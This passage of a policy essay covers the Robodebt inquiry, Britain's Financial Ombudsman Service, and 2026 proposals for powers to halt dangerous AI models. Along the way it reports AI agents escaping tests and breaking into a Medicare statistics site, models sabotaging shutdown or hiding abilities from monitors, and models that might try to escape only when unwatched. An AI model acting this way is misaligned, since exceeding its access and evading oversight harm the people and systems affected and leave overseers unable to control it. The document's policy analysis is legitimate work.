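Macleod testified that her office would have publicly called for the scheme to end if it had seen the 2014 advice during the inquiry, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). That may be too generous to her old office, because she also testified that her team already had concerns about averaging and that she could not persuade Glenn to include them in the final report, as The Canberra Times reported. The Royal Commission thought the doubts about the scheme's lawfulness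 should have been obvious to him. It also thought that he failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" by not getting outside legal advice, and that his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times.

Both criticisms can be true. The department deceived the Ombudsman, but Glenn didn't need its secret documents to compare an annual average with a fortnightly test, because an independent lawyer could have made that comparison from the statute.

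### Why the scheme continued until 2019

After Glenn's report, the department could say that it was carrying out the advice of an Ombudsman who had examined the system. In April 2019, the Ombudsman was pleased to find "significant progress" on the eight recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). The department had probably improved how it ran the scheme, but the scheme was still unlawful.

Other checks failed too. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected some averaged debts. But the tribunal did not publish these first-stage decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases. Ministers could also have asked for a proper legal opinion. According to The New Daily (2023), the Royal Commission thought the scheme would probably have ended if Christian Porter,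 the social services minister, had promptly done so in early 2017.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. In November, more than two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had billed.

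The scheme had by then recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily. In 2020 the government promised refunds, which it estimated at $721 million, and cancelled unpaid debts. It added $112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another $475 million after evidence from the Royal Commission strengthened the claimants' case.

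Most of the changes that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed for the Ombudsman would help it get information. It recommended that department heads and their staff have a legal duty to do their best to help an investigation, and that the Ombudsman should have wider powers to obtain information and should keep a log of what an agency tells it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government considered these changes complete by February 2026. The changes would make it harder to hide a legal opinion, but they wouldn't make an ombudsman ask for a second one.

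### Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service

The Financial Ombudsman Service has the power that Glenn lacked. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it decides complaints against banks, insurers and other financial firms by what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". An investigator proposes an outcome, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. That decision binds both sides if the customer accepts it, and she can still go to court if she does not. The firm cannot appeal on the merits, but it can ask a judge to review whether the decision was lawful.

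An ombudsman at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service must take account of the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice at the time. The ombudsman may reach a different result from a court, but must explain any departure from the law. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2008, in a case brought by the financial adviser Heather Moor & Edgecomb.

The Service's biggest test was payment protection insurance (PPI), which was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Banks sold tens of millions of policies, often to people who didn't know they had bought one or who could never have claimed, such as the self-employed. The Service received more than two million complaints about PPI. Between 2011 and 2019 firms paid customers over £38 billion, mostly without an ombudsman deciding the case.

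The banks had challenged this in court, arguing that they had followed the regulator's detailed rules on selling insurance and that the Service could not also hold them to the regulator's broad principles, such as treating customers fairly. In April 2011 the High Court ruled that the principles could require more than the detailed rules did, and that an ombudsman could find against a firm that had obeyed every specific rule. Article 82 of the EU's AI Act gives national authorities much the same power over high-risk AI, except that a single customer can trigger the ombudsman's power.

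Firms have long complained that the Service acts as a second regulator. An ombudsman's decision formally settles one dispute, but a bank with 100,000 similar contracts can expect the same result for the rest. It may then owe a large sum for conduct that the actual regulator had seen and not objected to. This problem of fair notice is worse than the one the US hotel group Wyndham had, because the FTC could not make Wyndham compensate every customer.

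The Service replies that it makes no rules, and decides each case on its facts as Parliament told it to. This is legally correct but not entirely convincing, because nobody can decide two million complaints consistently without something very like a rule. Its better defence is that it often sees a problem before the regulator does. In July 2008 it formally asked the regulator, then the Financial Services Authority, to deal with PPI as an industry-wide problem. The regulator did not publish new requirements for handling the complaints until August 2010, and the Service could not reasonably have made customers wait two years for them.

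Something similar happened with car loans. In January 2024 an ombudsman ruled for a customer whose lender had let the dealer earn more commission by charging her a higher interest rate. The complaint led the present regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to pause similar complaints, investigate the market and later design an industry-wide compensation scheme covering millions of loans.

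In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to make that division of labour formal:

- If the FCA's rules cover the conduct and the firm followed them, the Service would have to find that it had acted fairly.
- If the meaning of a rule is unclear, the Service would have to ask the FCA.
- The FCA would find it easier to take over when a problem could affect very large numbers of customers.
- Customers could not usually complain about something that happened more than ten years ago.

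The first of these needs an Act of Parliament. A smaller change took effect in January 2026, when the Service replaced its usual 8% interest on compensation with a rate one percentage point above the Bank of England's base rate.

The Service might still be able to deal with harms that no rule anticipated after the reform, because the FCA's rules include very general duties, such as the duty to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank whose new chatbot talked people into unsuitable loans could break that duty even if no specific rule mentioned chatbots. The reform would give the FCA the final say on what the duty means. That is better for fair notice, but customers may wait longer for an answer, and the FCA would sometimes be judging a practice it had failed to notice.

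### What an ombudsman for AI complaints would need

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, suggested an AI ombudsman similar to Britain's financial ombudsman, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues*. Britain still has no AI ombudsman. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported in February 2026 that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it.

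Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that the law is patchy and that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason, and systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

People often don't know that AI had anything to do with what happened to them. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, notes that this makes it close to impossible to complain or get compensation. Robodebt's victims received a bill, but a job applicant rejected by a program gets the same email as one rejected by a manager. The committee therefore wants to require organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and to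 explain fully why they use it. Without that duty, an ombudsman would hear mainly from people whose harm was obvious.

Even a well-informed applicant can't see discrimination in her own case, because she doesn't know how the program treated everyone else. An ombudsman would need the power to make a company test its system, for example by rerunning 1,000 old applications with only the names changed. Glenn only suggested that the department check a sizeable sample of its debts. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and it wanted a body able to audit them. But publishing an algorithm is less useful with a large AI model than with Robodebt, whose error anyone could find by hand, so the power to order tests matters more.

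The ombudsman would also need its own engineers and lawyers. Glenn's office could see that averaging produced wrong debts, but it relied on the department to say whether the practice was legal. An AI ombudsman that had to rely on a developer to say what its model could do would have the same problem.

The committee found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or fix a fault. A claimant shouldn't have to work out whether her bank or its software supplier was to blame. She could complain to the bank, which could then recover any compensation it paid from the supplier if the model was at fault. This would only work if the law stopped suppliers from excluding this liability in their contracts.

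The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a single AI oversight body that would act as the "central point of contact for raising concerns". Its main powers would be to set codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing. These are a regulator's powers, and a contact point does not by itself give people the right to have their cases decided. A separate ombudsman could make binding awards to individuals, up to a limit, and report patterns in complaints to the regulator, which would have to reply publicly by a fixed date. Binding awards would have helped people who complained about Robodebt, but protecting those who paid without complaining would have required an order covering the whole system.

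An AI ombudsman could receive too many complaints to investigate individually. During the PPI cases, companies sprang up to submit complaints in bulk for a share of the compensation. In April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives up to £250 a case after a small free allowance. A chatbot can now write a plausible complaint in seconds for free. An AI ombudsman would need to group similar complaints and investigate a sample from each group, which would also make patterns easier to spot.

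More staff would not help an ombudsman with harms that nobody complains about. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics site, no patient lost any data, and the agency that ran the site didn't know it had grounds for a complaint.

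## Proposed powers to stop dangerous AI in Britain, California and Congress

A binding award can compensate someone for what an AI system did, but it leaves the system running. Neither Britain nor the United States has a law written to let officials switch off a dangerous model. Between July and November 2026, as more cases of agents breaking out of tests came to light, politicians and one developer put forward five proposals for such a power. None of them was law by early December:

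- The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is a report by a committee of Britain's House of Commons, which published it on 18 November. The government usually replies to such reports within two months and is free to reject their recommendations.
- California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations the same day. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
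- The SAFE AI Act is an outline that three members of the US House of Representatives released on 19 November. They are still taking comments on the wording, so there is no bill yet.
- The FRONTIER Act is a bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). An updated version followed in November. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, it will lapse and somebody will have to introduce it again.
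- Anthropic wrote its own draft bill and had shown it to lawmakers by October. A company's draft has no official status unless a member of Congress introduces it.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would therefore cover models still in training and agents that the developer uses only internally.

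As the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

1. It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
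2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending".

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding to renew it.

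According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could also go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of each order. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day.

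Those terms address most of the complaints about the June letter to Anthropic, which gave no end date and no conditions. But 45 days is a long time to rely on a preliminary judgement. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, so a Secretary with this power could have kept it unavailable more than twice as long without making a full finding.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter relied partly on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite that risk again and argue that the new limits didn't apply, so the bill would protect developers less than it seems to.

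The bill covers only models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model could easily fall below the threshold. American officials could not designate such a model to bring it under the bill, as the European Commission can under EU rules.

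Commerce would depend a good deal on private inspectors to find out about dangers. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a body federally licensed to assess their safety. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary.

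The department's own expertise is less certain. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a blog post, says the bill never mentions CAISI, the department's existing AI testing unit, although an earlier draft gave CAISI's director much of the work. The post doubts that a new office would do better. Expertise matters most in an emergency, because a Secretary without good engineers to consult has to trust either the company or whoever is complaining about it.

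Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, describes the November update. The update adds an Office of AI Security, guaranteed access for verifiers inside companies, wider incident reporting that covers deception by models, and civil penalties for near misses. The penalties are sensible if they are for hiding a near miss, but if they are for having one, companies will have a reason not to look for near misses. The article mentions no change to the emergency orders.

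The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. The November update reportedly sets a federal minimum instead.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion, and requires the risk to be "foreseeable" and "imminent". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, lists three scenarios that would count: a model creates or releases a biological weapon, evades its developer's controls or conducts a cyberattack.

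The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use, rather than issue the order itself. This is an improvement on the June letter, which no judge reviewed. It needn't be slow, because American judges can grant temporary orders within hours.

Other parts of the draft are harder to defend. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, counted from when they finished their assessment rather than when they first saw the danger. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The draft would also bar other federal agencies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Since the judge's power reportedly covers release or use, it isn't clear that anyone could stop a training run under this law.

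### Broader wording in three proposals

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They announced no casualty figure or list of scenarios, but they promised due process. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further.

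California would go furthest in some respects. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified ways of shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

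The required shutdown procedures are a good idea, because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply in June. With that little time, a developer whose model ran hospital software would need to have worked out in advance what else would stop if the model were shut down.

California's power would also matter well beyond the state because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). But the announcement does not define an emergency, set an end date for an order or name anyone who could overturn it. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), officials could act against systems they "deem dangerous", which is a very broad trigger.

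The British committee found ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any power to halt deployment, weak controls on training and internal use, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. Its summary does not specify what evidence would justify a halt or how long one could last. The committee insists that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government accountable to Parliament.

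The committee also stresses that the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is not a regulator. Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and the committee wants to protect that cooperation. This is a good reason to give the power to stop models to a different body, because a company is likely to show testers less if they can also stop its models.

Britain's bigger problem is that it lacks jurisdiction over the American and Chinese companies that, as the committee acknowledges, develop most of the leading models. A British order could cut off users in Britain, as Italy's order cut off Italian users of ChatGPT, but it couldn't stop a training run in California. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be the obvious exception.

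| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Training and internal use | Time limit and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed conduct | Commerce Secretary | Covers both | 45 days, then renewable terms of 90; hearing and federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Same figures, three scenarios | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Release or use; training unclear | Judge rules first; no fixed term reported |
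| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Announcement names nobody | Announcement does not specify | "Due process" promised |
| California | "An emergency" | State officials | Testing covers training; reach of shutdown orders unclear | None in the announcement |
| Commons committee | None in the summary | Government, accountable to Parliament | Wants stronger controls on both | None in the summary |

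### Duties to prevent harms nobody has listed

The Commons committee is the only one of the five that clearly calls for a general duty. This duty would legally require AI developers to prevent harm, much as the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect people.

The effect of the duty on developers would depend heavily on how Parliament limits it. Employers must do only what is "reasonably practicable", but the committee's summary attaches no such limit to the duty on developers. Any model with hundreds of millions of users will cause some harm, so an absolute duty would put every large developer in breach. The committee also wants the government to define harms and acceptable risks. That would give developers a clearer idea of what the law requires, but if the definitions became a complete list, the duty would no longer cover unforeseen harms.

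The American proposals mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is fairly open, but it covers only risks that fit the bill's definition of catastrophe. A Senate draft might go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so Californians could have gained a general duty of care but lost the more specific duties in state law.

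### Narrow and broad triggers

The argument for a narrow trigger is that officials could misuse the power to stop a model. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it relies on specialists for routine checks and lets Commerce intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to punish a company over a government contract would have to explain in writing how its model might kill 50 people, then defend that claim at a hearing.

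But the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not apply if a chatbot's bad advice about a common heart drug killed 60 people in different cities over a year. The deaths would not come from a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't among the listed kinds of conduct. The power would not cover the Medicare portal breach either, unless Commerce could show that the same agent was about to do something far worse.

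The SAFE AI Act's wording might cover the heart-drug case, since more patients could die next week. It would be harder to apply to a harm that builds up over years, such as a chatbot making lonely people lonelier, because the danger is not "immediate" at any point. California's wording could cover nearly anything, so a governor might declare an emergency because a chatbot was giving embarrassing answers about how the state handled a wildfire. Politicians would hold this power, and Newsom attacks President Trump at length in his announcement.

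Tech Times reports a cruder objection from the critics of casualty thresholds, who call Anthropic's proposal autocratic and accuse it of letting technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. This is unfair, because the threshold describes a risk, so officials can act before anyone dies. A company that killed 49 people would still be subject to the ordinary law of injury and crime. Anthropic also didn't invent the figures, which appear in SB 53, the California law on frontier models that took effect in 2026.

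The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a better objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, but the emergency power applies only to a catastrophic risk. Commerce could therefore receive a dozen reports of escaped agents and still be unable to order the company to take its test machines offline. The post also warns that a developer can reduce its reports by training models not to escape, or by accidentally training them to try only when nobody is watching.

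The threshold is also hard to apply to something new. An official who learns that an AI agent has entered a power company's network can't reliably tell whether it endangers 40 people or 60. Officials would have very little evidence on which to base an estimate for an escaped AI model. OSHA had decades of medical evidence on asbestos and still lost its 1983 case, partly because a court doubted its estimate of deaths.

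The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Its reporting threshold is ten deaths or $100 million in damage, which shows that such numbers are partly arbitrary. Companies would also have to report a model that sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid an ability from its monitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Those events are much easier to recognise than a future death toll, and recognising them doesn't require guessing what the model will do next.

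A narrow trigger protects companies only if officials have no broader power to use instead. Lutnick had no law designed for stopping a chatbot, so he used an export law. If Congress writes an emergency power that covers only the most extreme cases, a future Secretary worried about a slightly less extreme case may well also use a law written for another purpose.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a kind of rule that would apply without an emergency. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would sacrifice large benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he thinks AI is now improving so fast that developers need to slow down enough to steer it.

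His outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would apply to every such model, so nobody would have to identify a danger first. That makes it useful against unforeseen harms, which often take weeks to notice. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, so a 60-day wait would have been just long enough. But the speed limit restricts only one use of a model, and it would not have kept that agent off the internet.

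Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic has adopted a version of the rule for itself, but with a wait of only 14 days. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. One defence of the shorter wait is that a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that don't, which is why he wants a law. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

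### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. Large developers can afford auditors and evaluators and can wait months, but a smaller competitor might not survive the expense and delay.

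This objection has decent replies. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall only on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, which few start-ups have done. A speed limit also hurts the companies with the strongest models most, because they have the most to gain from using those models to build the next ones. In December 2026 those companies were Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge fits Anthropic's October draft better than Amodei's November plan. Anthropic had lost its two newest products to a government letter, and its draft law would make such letters much harder to send, set a high threshold for stopping a model and let developers pay their own evaluators. Several of those limits are reasonable anyway, and judges should probably have a bigger role than they had in June. But Congress would be wise to treat the draft as evidence from an interested party and ask someone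 else to define when the government can stop a model.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some people would rather not create a new power. Gregory Dickinson, a Nebraska law professor, for example, would leave most new harms to the courts. Governments also have more AI law than they did a few years ago. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws on frontier models that California, New York and Illinois have passed. The June letter showed that an American official can already take a model offline in an afternoon.

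The state laws mainly cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's announcement lists emergency shutdown authority as new, so the state evidently does not think SB 53 provides it. The June letter is a poor argument for relying on existing law, because its legal basis was doubtful and untested in court. A new statute could grant that kind of power and also set limits on it.

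Britain has less to rely on. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced it. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but that they had not used this power by mid-October. The power might help with abusive images, but it seems a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a government server. Ministers would also have to write the regulations before anyone could enforce them.

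Courts would remain important under all five proposals because they can compensate victims and overturn bad orders. But they usually act late, and passing a new law after an emergency begins takes too long. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.
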